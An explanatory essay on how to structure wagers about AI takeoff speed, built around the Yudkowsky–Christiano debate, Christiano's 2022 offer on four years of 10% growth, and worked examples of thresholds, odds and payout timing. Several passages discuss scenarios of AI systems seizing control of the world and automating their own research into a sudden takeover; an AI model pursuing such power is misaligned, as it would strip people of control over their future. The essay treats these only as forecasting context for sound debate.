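# How to design a bet on AI takeoff: growth thresholds, deadlines and payment before a catastrophe

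## What the parties disagree about, and what a bet has to specify

A bet on AI takeoff is a wager between people who disagree about how fast advanced artificial intelligence will transform the world. Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects go from modest to overwhelming. Kokotajlo, in a study for the research group AI Impacts, uses nearly the same definition and warns that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. The argument goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it before thousands of blog readers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected the change to take decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected it to take anywhere from hours to a few years.

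The two positions are usually called "slow" and "fast" takeoff, but these names are misleading. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. People now call much quicker takeoffs slow. Astral Codex Ten describes a forecast by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them. Such a takeoff is slow only in that its intermediate stage lasts long enough for people to notice. "Gradual" and "abrupt" are better names. A third group expects neither kind of takeoff.

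### Three views

People with the gradual view think AI will cause several years of very fast economic growth before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Their best-known advocate is Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that made ChatGPT possible. He argues that before anybody can build an incredibly capable AI, somebody can build a slightly worse one that would still be worth a fortune. For growth to stay flat until the end, companies would have to pass up that money for years.

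People with the abrupt view expect growth to stay near normal until AI ends or transforms the world within a short time. In the chat logs that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published, Yudkowsky objected to a description of his side as forecasting 3,000% growth. He mainly expected growth of about 5% a year, and then for everybody to die within seconds. He granted that weaker systems would come first, but doubted that they would change world output much. He argued that regulation and slow adoption hold new technology back, and that if governments cared so much about doubling GDP, they would already have opened their borders and let people build houses. He also pointed to processes that do very little below a threshold, such as the reaction in a nuclear pile, which dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last but keeps growing if it is 1.001 times the size.

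On the ordinary-growth view, neither explosive growth nor catastrophe will come within the period of the bet. Most forecasts by economists fit this view. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US growth of 2.5% a year. Even assuming very rapid progress in AI, the experts forecast growth of only around 4%. They disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. A bet on whether AI passes some test by 2030 could therefore fail to address their main disagreement.

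The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same survey, gives the economists' reasons. Electrification and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity. Power stations and data centers take years to build, populations are aging, and some respondents noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but he expects the effects to take decades.

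Few people hold any of these views with certainty. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three around the time of his debate with Yudkowsky. Someone who holds the gradual view can also expect several years of spectacular growth to end in disaster. In November 2026, Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, saw a high risk that AI systems would take control of the world from people within three years. He put the chance at roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly as they could.

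### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. "Real" GWP leaves out the effect of rising prices. If the money value of output rises 8% while prices rise 5%, real output grows by a little under 3%. The International Monetary Fund puts real world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026).

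Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to a total that includes the gains of earlier years. Output of 100 that grows by 18.9% a year reaches 118.9 after one year, 141.4 after two, 168.2 after three and 200 after four. Growth of 25% a year, the result of dividing 100% by four, would multiply output by 2.4 over the same four years. The exact annual rate for a doubling in n years is 2^(1/n) − 1.

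| Output doubles in | Growth per year | Output after four years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% | 112 |
| 8 years | 9.1% | 141 |
| 4 years | 18.9% | 200 |
| 2 years | 41.4% | 400 |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,600 |

The top row roughly describes recent decades. Small differences in the growth rate add up over a long period. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that US output in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion at 3.5% growth and $43.7 trillion at 2.5%.

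Published forecasts span the range in this table. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) found that estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) use "explosive growth" to mean world growth above 30% a year, a rate at which output doubles in about two years and eight months. They contrast explosive growth with economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise US output by less than 2% in total over ten years.

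Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a paper for the Anthropic Institute, model several cases between now and 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year, which would double output in five years. The economists in the 2026 survey forecast much slower growth, even assuming rapid AI progress. Their 80% range for US growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%, and at 7% output doubles in about ten years.

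### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

In 2018 Christiano stated the gradual view in terms of how quickly world output doubles. He predicted that output will complete a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also predicted that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one.

Two made-up growth paths show how the definition works. In the first, annual growth runs at 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 50% and then 100%. Output grows by a factor of 2.7 over years two to five, before it doubles in the sixth year alone, so the takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense. In the second, annual growth runs at 3%, 4%, 10%, 25% and then 100%. Output grows by just 47% over the four years before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast, even though a year of 25% growth would itself be historic.

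Kokotajlo applied a general version of the test to estimates of GWP that reach far back into prehistory. He looked for any time when output doubled in n years without having first doubled in 4n years or less. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. This somewhat supports the gradual side, though the figures for remote dates are very rough and one of the two exceptions may be agriculture, which is about as large as any change in the record.

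Yudkowsky was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as the one-year doubling. So he and Christiano do disagree about the definition, but it can't be used as a bet as it stands because it specifies the order of two events and no date. Someone who expects neither doubling this century has no side to take, and Yudkowsky would win at a point when, on his own account, everyone is dead.

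### Two sides, three views

A yes-or-no bet has two sides, so if three parties hold different views, either two of them take the same side or one has no stake in the bet.

| Question | Gradual view | Abrupt view | Ordinary-growth view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be several years of very fast growth before the deadline? | Yes | No | No |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe before the deadline? | Perhaps, after the growth | Yes | No |
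| Will a four-year doubling precede the first one-year doubling? | Yes | No | Neither will happen |

Suppose three people estimate the chance of several years of very fast growth before 2040. Anna, who holds the gradual view, gives it 60%. Ben, who holds the abrupt view, gives it 10%, with 70% on a sudden catastrophe and 20% on nothing much happening. Carla, who expects ordinary growth, gives it 5%. Anna could easily find odds for a bet with either of the others. Ben and Carla are only five points apart and would struggle to find odds worth betting at, even though Ben expects a catastrophe to kill him by 2040 and Carla expects no catastrophe.

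### Stakes and odds

Each side of a bet puts up a stake, and the winner takes both. The ratio of the stakes is the odds, which determine the implied probability of each outcome, meaning the probability at which the bet is fair. It equals the stake on that outcome divided by the total of both stakes. If Anna stakes $1 on fast growth and Ben stakes $4 against it, the implied probability of fast growth is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. At that probability, Anna would win $4 one time in five and lose $1 the other four times, so she would break even on average.

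Anna thinks the chance is 60%, so she expects to gain $2.00 on average (0.6 × $4 − 0.4 × $1). Ben thinks it is 10%, so he expects to gain $0.50 on average (0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $4). Both would expect to profit at any implied probability between 10% and 60%, and they bargain over where in that range to settle. Someone who knows only the terms can infer that one of them puts the chance above 20% and the other puts it below.

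The sums are often small, and people bet on such questions mainly because a bet forces them to make a claim precise enough for someone else to check. Without such a claim, almost any outcome can be made to fit either view. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, however sudden, someone would find earlier systems that had foreshadowed the last one. The gradual side could then say it had been right in some sense all along. Writing down the terms beforehand prevents both sides from reinterpreting the outcome in this way. A bet also gives people something to lose if they are wrong. If a forecaster talks confidently about 30% growth but declines even odds on 15%, that suggests they are less confident than they sounded.

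### The parts of a bet

Every bet on takeoff through economic growth has to settle six things:

- the growth threshold, which is the rate that output must exceed for one side to win
- the window, or the number of years over which the parties measure growth or over which it must last
- the deadline, after which the other side wins if the event has not happened
- the statistic, meaning whose figures count, for which country or for the whole world, and in which revision
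- the judge, who decides when the figures are missing or the parties read them differently
- the payment: how much, in what form, and when each side hands it over

A complete bet might go like this. Anna wins if the World Bank's figures for real GWP show growth above 15% in each of three consecutive calendar years ending before 2040. Otherwise Ben wins. A friend they both trust rules on disputes. Within a month of the ruling, Ben pays Anna $4 if he loses, or Anna pays Ben $1 if she loses.

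Changing one part of the bet can change who should accept it. If the threshold were 4% instead of 15%, Carla might well move to Anna's side. If the deadline were 2028, Anna might refuse, since there would hardly be time for three years of fast growth. The statistic needs to be chosen as carefully as the threshold and deadline, because official output figures come out late and may miss much of what AI produces.

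Bets on takeoff differ from bets on elections or horse races because a person who expects the world to end cannot collect afterwards. Ben thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, but that includes a 70% chance that nobody will be left to pay him. Without those payments, his average gain of 50 cents becomes an average loss of 20 cents.

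## Christiano's 2022 offer to Yudkowsky, and why it satisfied neither

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of September 2021 looking for something to bet on. They talked on Discord, with several other researchers joining in, and began with Yudkowsky's line-by-line criticism of the essay in which Christiano had defined slow takeoff. Yudkowsky kept saying that events surprised people who reasoned like Christiano. His favorite example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano thought this was nonsense. He told Yudkowsky that anyone who wants credit for future surprises has to predict something in advance, and he offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky named.

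### The search for a bet in 2021

Christiano suggested betting on the economic value of language models and coding models after two, five and ten years, their scores on standard tests, wages in various industries, and the price of computing power. None of these led to a bet. Yudkowsky expected growth of about 5% a year followed by sudden death, and he didn't claim to know much about the years before the end. To predict a near-term number, he would extend the trend line or look up skilled forecasters' predictions. Christiano would mostly extend the trend line too.

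They looked for a bet on Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. Christiano guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if lots of programmers adopted it within two. If Christiano made a specific forecast, Yudkowsky could imagine betting on "literally anything else". But Christiano doubted that a product's failure would surprise him any more than it would Yudkowsky, and thought only a big jump in value would. They then considered betting on whether Codex's income would grow smoothly or in jumps, but Yudkowsky worried that competition between sellers could hold income down however useful the product became.

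Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed a bet on how many AI benchmarks in a chosen basket would improve faster than their trend. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted that he and Christiano could settle on what counted as a break in a trend. He also expected benchmarks to stay on trend for the bad reason that developers aim at them. If he proposed a trend of his own, such as the shrinking time AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it, he expected Christiano to forecast the same thing.

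Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, tried to explain why they kept failing to agree on a bet. On his reading, Yudkowsky thinks that general intelligence is what gives an AI its power over the world, and that it will jump straight from absent to human level or above. Christiano thinks that AI systems will gain increasingly general skills and have a larger effect with each one. Until the jump Yudkowsky expects, both extrapolate trends, so they agree on basically everything. Shah concluded that they didn't seem to have a bet that would resolve before the "end times".

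He slightly overstated the agreement. Carl Shulman, a researcher who mostly sided with Christiano, said that huge kinks in the graphs of AI progress on programming or competition mathematics would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky accepted that, though he wouldn't predict such kinks within the next three years. Christiano said he would be surprised if one clever idea helped more than a fourfold increase in computing power. When he looked up the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, he found it had made machine translation about 10 to 100 times more efficient, and he counted this as evidence against his own view. So they expected somewhat different things before the end. But Yudkowsky's view allowed more of these jumps without requiring one by any particular date, which made it hard to set a deadline for a bet.

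Yudkowsky also suggested that a machine might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, while the economy was still growing normally. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky hesitated, and they didn't bet. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at perhaps 65% if the end was fairly distant and 40% if it was within about five years, and he worried that growth might reach 7% without much help from AI. At Christiano's odds, Yudkowsky would have won $2 for every $1 he staked if the proof came first, and he could have collected before the end of the world. But Christiano soon added that such a proof would not surprise him much, so a win would have given Yudkowsky's view only mild support.

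They disagreed more plainly about world output. Late in their first session, Christiano proposed a bet on whether there would be a single year of 10% growth before doom, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, but granted that if it were clearly due to AI, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's story coming true. He wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky couldn't win until doom, so they would need a way to give him credit sooner. Yudkowsky replied that in some sad scenarios there would be a tiny benefit in Christiano declaring him right six months before the end. Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months, but expected the truth to be clear by then with or without a bet. Yudkowsky doubted that other people would notice. They ended the session without agreeing on terms.

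### The terms of the offer

Christiano returned to the idea in 2022, in the comments on a post about his and Yudkowsky's predictions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky had pointed out that he had already named three events that looked more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, somebody spending $10 trillion on training an AI model, and the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano made an offer on economic growth but turned down the other two. He had never expected many programmers to earn that much, and he thought people would have to confront the risk from misaligned AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on a single model.

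He gave a 25% chance that real economic growth would exceed 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Both men would have to find the accounting plausible and feel that the growth came from automation, not from something like recovery after a pandemic. Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked too close for four such years to happen first.

Christiano would stake $1 against Yudkowsky's $3, which implies a 25% chance of Christiano winning, though he didn't say how much he would bet. One reason the figure looks low for the best-known advocate of the gradual view is that he could be right about takeoff and still lose, for instance if the fast growth began in 2043 or ran at 9% a year. He had also given a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

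Yudkowsky gave no probability for these terms. In an earlier discussion, a commenter trying to reconstruct his view gave a probability of far less than 30% to a related claim, that a four-year doubling will precede the first one-year doubling. The commenter reasoned that too many things have to go right. Researchers have to build AI that can transform the economy, it must not lead to superintelligence within four years, businesses have to adopt it across many industries, and regulators have to let them.

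Shulman had argued against the last of these conditions in 2021. He went through the American economy by sector and found that the law already permits automation in large parts of it, including trillions of dollars of manufacturing, about a trillion in restaurants, shops and hotels, over a trillion in finance and nearly half a trillion in software. Yudkowsky answered that someone using the same reasoning in early 2020 would have predicted that some country would quickly build Covid vaccine factories and sell doses before American regulators approved them. Shulman replied that drugs are among the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, and that historical growth figures already reflect a normal amount of human folly. His reply on vaccines is good, but it supports fast growth only if AI is very useful for several years before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, which Yudkowsky also disputed.

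Growth of 10% a year for four years raises output by 46%, so Christiano could win with much less than the doubling in his 2018 definition. He didn't specify whose output he meant, but he and Yudkowsky had been discussing the world economy.

The condition about automation mattered to Yudkowsky because a full one-year recovery from a 10% fall in output counts as 11% growth. But rebounds rarely last four years, so the length of the window already removes most of that risk. An investment boom in computing is harder to classify. In 2021 Yudkowsky imagined a world in which making computing capacity is 2.5% of the economy and then quadruples. That would add 7.5 percentage points to growth, and with 3% growth elsewhere the total would pass Christiano's threshold. Yudkowsky said this would feel to him like part of the story of an AI explosion. Christiano also expected computing to grow before the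 end, to perhaps 10% or 20% of output. Both could therefore take the same year of 10% growth as confirmation of their own views.

Christiano named no published statistic and no outside judge. Requiring both parties to find the accounting scheme plausible protects them from official figures that miss much of what AI produces, but it also lets either one avoid losing by rejecting the scheme. That might work for two friends betting small sums or their reputations, but it would not work for strangers betting serious money.

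### The early-settlement clause

Without a way to win early, Yudkowsky would have to survive until the 2040s to collect, which he thought unlikely. Christiano said he would concede, for example, if a year of growth below 10% were followed by a year of 50% growth. He would also concede if it became clear enough that AI systems doing AI research would cause a singularity, an explosion of technological progress, before there was time for rapid growth.

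Yudkowsky wins if growth jumps from below 10% to 50%, even though he expected no boom. That year would count as the first of the four that Christiano needs, but the jump suggests that growth is rising too steeply to leave time for three more. If growth rose gradually, it would pass through 12%, 20% and 35% first.

The second example follows from Christiano's picture of how AI takes over AI research. In 2021 he described a sequence in which AI output doubles in about a year while people drive the progress, then in six months once AI takes over, then in three months, and so on. If the times keep halving, they add up to 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. Physical limits would end the sequence at some point, but on these numbers the explosion comes only about a year after AI takes over the research. For Christiano to win, growth above 10% would have to begin roughly three years before AI takes over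 the research. He thought AI would most likely be changing the economy by then. The most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible, which he called unlikely but coherent, was one in which the earlier systems had no physical economic impact. Yudkowsky would win the second example if that happened.

In Yudkowsky's main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year until catastrophe and never reaches 50%, so the clause's only numerical condition would probably never help him. He would have to rely on the second condition, which requires Christiano to agree that time has run out. In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that he would look at the state of AI near the end and think "oh no this is bad", but he didn't think he would expect a fast takeoff even then.

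### Christiano's own complaints

Christiano called it "kind of unsatisfying" to pay only just before the end, on somewhat arbitrary conditions. He saw no easy way around this, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. A later deadline would raise Christiano's probability of four fast years, but make Yudkowsky wait even longer to win if the world survives.

He also considered a higher threshold, but his own probability would then start to fall, and he guessed that they would learn more from disagreeing about more probable events. The scoring system they used for their Olympiad predictions shows why. They staked credibility, measured in bits, instead of cash. If one forecaster gains a bit on another, an observer who had trusted them equally should give the winner twice the weight.

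Suppose Yudkowsky's probability for the four fast years was 5%, against Christiano's 25%. If the growth came, Christiano would deserve 25/5 = 5 times as much weight as Yudkowsky, a gain of 2.3 bits. If it didn't, Yudkowsky would deserve 95/75 = 1.27 times as much weight as Christiano, a gain of about a third of a bit. If the threshold were raised until the probabilities were 5% for Christiano and 1% for Yudkowsky, Christiano could still gain a factor of five, but he would expect to do so only 5% of the time instead of 25%. By his own estimates, his average gain would fall from 0.32 bits to 0.06.

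Even at the original threshold, Yudkowsky would gain only a third of a bit of evidence from a win, and he would have to wait until the 2040s for it. The gain is small because Christiano already thought four fast years probably wouldn't happen. Christiano remarked in the same comment that evidence usually undermines a worldview modestly and seldom falsifies it.

### Who would collect, and when

| World | Who wins | When | Is the money of use? |
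|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual growth, with four years above 10% | Christiano | Once the figures for the fourth year are out, in 2031 at the earliest | Yes, though perhaps not for long if a catastrophe follows |
| Abrupt end with warning | Yudkowsky, if Christiano agrees that time has run out | Perhaps months before the end | Barely |
| Abrupt end without warning | Yudkowsky is right but cannot collect | Never | No |
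| Ordinary growth to 2045 | Yudkowsky | Between 2042 and 2045 | Yes |

The 2031 date assumes that 2027 is the first fast year, since growth in 2026 is far below 10%. In the bottom row, Yudkowsky can win before the deadline. The last four-year window before 2045 runs from 2041 to 2044, so if no fast run is under way and growth in 2041 is 10% or less, he wins when that year's figures come out.

Yudkowsky would get money he can enjoy only if growth stays ordinary until 2045, in which case his forecast of an early catastrophe has failed. He would be paid for a prediction he shares with Carla, who expects neither explosive growth nor catastrophe.

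Ben's probabilities from the earlier example (10% fast growth, 70% sudden catastrophe, 20% nothing much) show how much the early-settlement clause is worth to someone with the abrupt view. On Christiano's terms, he stakes $3 to win $1. On average, he would gain $0.60 if he could always collect (0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $3), but lose $0.10 if he could collect only when nothing much happens (0.2 × $1 − 0.1 × $3).

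Suppose that, of the 70 percentage points Ben assigns to catastrophe, 20 are for cases with enough warning for the clause to pay him. He at least breaks even if a dollar paid at that stage is worth 50 cents or more to him, which is a high value for money he may have only a few months to spend. If only 5 of the 70 points come with warning, he loses on average even if he values that dollar in full. The clause therefore does little for people who expect catastrophe without warning, who hold the most extreme version of the abrupt view.

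Credibility might be worth more than money in the months before an abrupt catastrophe. If Christiano publicly conceded while there was still time to act, governments and AI companies might take Yudkowsky's advice more seriously. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he would love to have such credit while a year or two was left. The credibility is a better argument for the clause than the cash, but Christiano would have to concede while the outcome was still in doubt.

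### Why a yes-or-no trigger works badly near the end

Christiano risks paying on a false alarm. Suppose that in 2030 AI systems do most of the research at the leading companies while the world economy grows by 5%. Yudkowsky argues that no time is left, and Christiano reluctantly pays. Regulators then slow the research, businesses spread the existing systems through the economy, and output grows by 15% a year from 2031 to 2034. Christiano would have won the bet, but he has already paid. He could demand near certainty before conceding, but then Yudkowsky would get his money days before the catastrophe, or not at all. A stricter standard of proof makes mistaken payments rarer but late or missed payments more common.

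In November 2026 Christiano warned of a roughly 50% risk of an AI takeover within three years if developers rush, which shows how hard the judgement would be. Four years of fast growth starting in 2027 would end in 2030, after those three years. Yudkowsky could argue that he is close to winning under the early-settlement clause. Christiano could answer that a 50% risk is far from "clear enough", that developers may slow down, and that an AI takeover need not stop the economy from growing. Both arguments are reasonable, and the terms give no way of choosing between them.

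Small differences in timing or measurement can also decide the bet. If growth is 9.9% one year and 50% the next, Yudkowsky wins under the first example in the clause. If it is 10.1% and then 50%, Christiano has completed two of his four years. Statistical agencies often revise growth figures by more than that 0.2-percentage-point difference, which could turn a $1 loss for Christiano into a $3 gain.

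Or suppose growth runs at 12%, 20% and 35%, and it then becomes clear that the world will not last another year. Output has risen by 81% in three years. Nearly anyone would call that a victory for the gradual view, and Yudkowsky's forecast of 5% growth was far too low. But Christiano loses his whole stake because he is a year short of winning everything. A payout that rose with the amount of growth would avoid this all-or-nothing result.

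A yes-or-no condition causes fewer problems when no catastrophe is near. If growth stays at 3% until the 2040s, nobody will argue about whether it averaged 3.0% or 3.2%, and the loser will be around to pay. Near a catastrophe, the parties would have to settle a result close to the threshold quickly, with poor data, when both had more urgent concerns.

No reply from Yudkowsky appears under the comment where Christiano made the offer, and there is no sign that the two ever signed a bet on growth. His silence is weak evidence of what he thought of the terms. But he had complained in 2021 that events such as a $10 trillion training run were ways for Christiano's view to win, not his own. Four years of 10% growth is another such event. Christiano thought that a better version of the bet probably existed and said he was open to one.

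## Choosing the growth rate and the number of years

Christiano's four years above 10% is only one way to turn "very fast growth" into a condition that published figures can settle. Bets on growth mostly use four kinds:

- one year above a threshold, such as the 15% and 30% in contracts that people have signed
- several consecutive years above a threshold, as in Christiano's offer
- a cumulative multiple, meaning that output must reach some multiple of an earlier level within a window
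- an order condition, under which one event must come before another, as in Christiano's 2018 definition of slow takeoff

The same run of growth can satisfy one combination of growth rate and number of years but fail another that sounds similar, so the choice between them can change who wins the bet.

### How much growth each condition requires

If output grows 10% a year, it increases by a factor of only 1.46 in four years and takes seven years and three months to double. Over four years, 15% annual growth multiplies output by 1.75, and 30% multiplies it by 2.86.

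Requiring a run of consecutive years is also stricter than requiring a multiple of starting output, because growth has to pass the threshold every year. One bad year, caused by a war or a financial crisis, resets the count to zero. Suppose the threshold is 10% and growth over four years is 20%, 25%, 5% and 30%. Output doubles, but growth never stays above 10% for more than two years in a row.

A bet on a cumulative multiple can still pay out after a bad year, but over a long window it can also pay out for growth that is not explosive. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed to pay if output by the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level. Steady growth of 7.2% a year would be enough. That rate would be extraordinary for the world as a whole, but output would still take ten years to double.

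The threshold also has to be well above any growth that could happen without AI. World growth peaked at nearly 6% a year in the 1960s, according to the estimates Kokotajlo used in his study of past doublings. A 7% threshold is uncomfortably close to that, while 10% leaves a reasonable margin.

### Two growth paths

Two invented economies each start with output of 100 after a long period of 3% growth. On path A, growth in successive years is 3%, 4%, 6%, 10.5%, 20%, 45% and 100%, so output rises to 103, 107, 114, 125, 151, 218 and 437. On path B, growth is 3%, 3%, 4%, 8% and 50%, so output rises to 103, 106, 110, 119 and 179, and then the world ends.

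| Condition | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| One year above 15% | Met in year 5 | Met in year 5 |
| One year above 30% | Met in year 6 | Met in year 5 |
| Ten-year average above 6% | Met in year 6 | Met in year 5 |
| Output doubles within four years | Met in year 6 | Never met: output rises 74% |
| Four consecutive years above 10% | Met in year 7 | Never met |
| Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Met in year 6 | Neither happens, unless the end counts as a one-year doubling |

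The fast-growth side eventually wins every version of the bet on path A, but a bettor who chose the 15% threshold wins two years before one who chose Christiano's terms. If a catastrophe came at the end of year 6, a bettor who needed four years of growth above 10% would never win, even though output had more than doubled in the previous four years.

In Path B, growth stays close to normal until one enormous year, and then everyone dies. Ben, who holds the abrupt view, expected roughly this, yet he would owe Anna money under either one-year threshold. Under Christiano's early-settlement clause, a jump from below 10% to 50% counts as a win for the abrupt side, so Anna would owe Ben.

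Whether Anna deserves to win on path B depends on her opponent. Carla expected ordinary growth and said there would be no such year, so she was wrong and should pay. A one-year threshold therefore works well for a bet between the gradual and ordinary-growth views. But in a bet between the gradual and abrupt views, the gradual side would be paid for the final jump as if it had been years of growth.

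A longer window doesn't fix this if the condition is an average. On path B, the 50% year alone adds five percentage points to the ten-year average, which rises from 3.6% in year 4 to 8.3% in year 5. To exclude the jump, the condition has to require either fast growth in several separate years or a doubling that finishes before the jump begins.

### How quickly growth can accelerate

There may not be enough time for several separate years of fast growth. Suppose the growth rate starts at 10% a year and doubles every t years. After T years it is 10% × 2^(T/t), which reaches 100% when T = t × log₂10, or about 3.3t.

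Growth of 100% a year is a reasonable place to stop counting, since output then doubles annually and the parties will have more pressing concerns than the bet. If the growth rate doubles every t years, it takes about 3.3t years to rise from 10% to 100%, so t must be at least about 1.2 years for four years to fit in that range. If growth accelerates faster than that, the gradual side can correctly predict a boom and still not get the four years it needs before growth reaches 100%.

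| Growth rate doubles every | Years from 10% to 100% | Years from 15% to 100% | Years from 30% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 1.2 years | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 6.6 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 years | 16.6 | 13.7 | 8.7 |

The limit depends slightly on where calendar years start and end. Official figures give average growth over a year, so a year can count as fast even if growth was only 7% at its start. For four fast years to fit, t has to be about 1.05 with lucky timing and about 1.35 with unlucky timing. On path A, the growth rate doubles roughly every 11 months once it passes 10%, so the fourth fast year is also the year in which output doubles.

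Past accelerations were far slower than this. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson notes that annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then a few hundred to reach 3%. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so the growth rate doubled about once a century in the second period. A naive extrapolation gives another tenfold rise, to 30%, within a few decades. If that rise took 30 years, t would be about nine years and a four-year window would fit easily.

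AI could change how quickly growth accelerates. If each doubling of the whole economy took half as long as the last, as Christiano described for AI research, the growth rate would double within a year, leaving no room for a four-year window. Physical production will probably lag behind research, but nobody knows by how much.

The gradual side can protect itself by shortening the window. A window of two years above 10% fits if t is at least 0.6 years, or about seven months, because growth then takes at least two years to go from 10% to 100%. But more recoveries from recessions and last-minute jumps would also satisfy a two-year condition. Raising the threshold makes the window harder to fit. If t is one year, growth takes less than two years to go from 30% to 100%, so a condition of three years above 30% would be nearly useless.

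### When the order condition holds

An order condition can cope with somewhat faster acceleration, because it counts the total growth over four years, however unevenly it is spread. Output also doubles over any four-year interval that contains a one-year doubling, unless output fell in the other years, so the bet has to require that the four-year doubling finish before the one-year doubling begins. If it required only that the four-year doubling finish first, the gradual side could win on almost any jump, because the four-year comparison starts from a lower level and output reaches twice that level sooner.

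The blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually and still fail the condition, because it might have little effect on the economy until it is almost powerful enough to transform it. Output would then take off quickly despite the gradual progress in the technology.

Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the preceding four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to 100% of human output. That nearly doubles total output, and growth in human output completes the doubling.

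If human output grows by 3% a year, total output in this model grows by 5.7%, 10.7%, 23.8%, 53.3% and 101.5% in successive years. It rises by a factor of 2.2 over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow by the 2018 definition. But output grows by more than 10% in only three of those years. So in Christiano's own model, he would be right about the order of the doublings but wouldn't win his bet with Yudkowsky until the end of the fifth year, when output doubles.

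Takeoff would count as slow only if AI output grew no more than about threefold each year. If it grew fivefold each year, the economy would first double in the year when AI output went from about a third of human output to five-thirds. Total output would have risen by only about half over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

When he wrote this, Christiano thought AI output was growing more than threefold a year. He expected several things to slow the takeoff, such as work that still needs both people and AI, the time it takes to build computers, and investment that can't keep rising so steeply. But AI systems may concentrate on AI research and speed up their own development while they are still a small part of the economy. He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this definition from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of it in cases close to the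 boundary. He gave a truly sudden jump a probability of less than 10%.

He also thought that some plausible measures of output would probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on the value assigned to AI research. If growth is likely to fall near the boundary between the two, the bet could depend on how accountants choose to value that research.

### Doublings in the past

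*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020), Kokotajlo's check of the historical record, found only two apparent fast takeoffs, both ancient. The earlier one, in which output doubled in the 6,000 years to 4000 BC, is less certain. It would count as a slow takeoff if output had already doubled over a period of 24,000 years or less. That is unlikely, because a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years at the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, but the records are sparse.

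The 300 years after 1300 also came close to qualifying. Output doubled in that time, having failed to double in the previous 1,200 years. Kokotajlo doesn't count this period, because an earlier stretch of 1,200 years, ending in 1200, contains a doubling. World output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery.

The pattern since then is smoother. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano uses the economist Brad DeLong's estimates to list how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The doublings took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, and the next had already lasted more than 20. The largest speedup from one doubling to the next is a factor of three.

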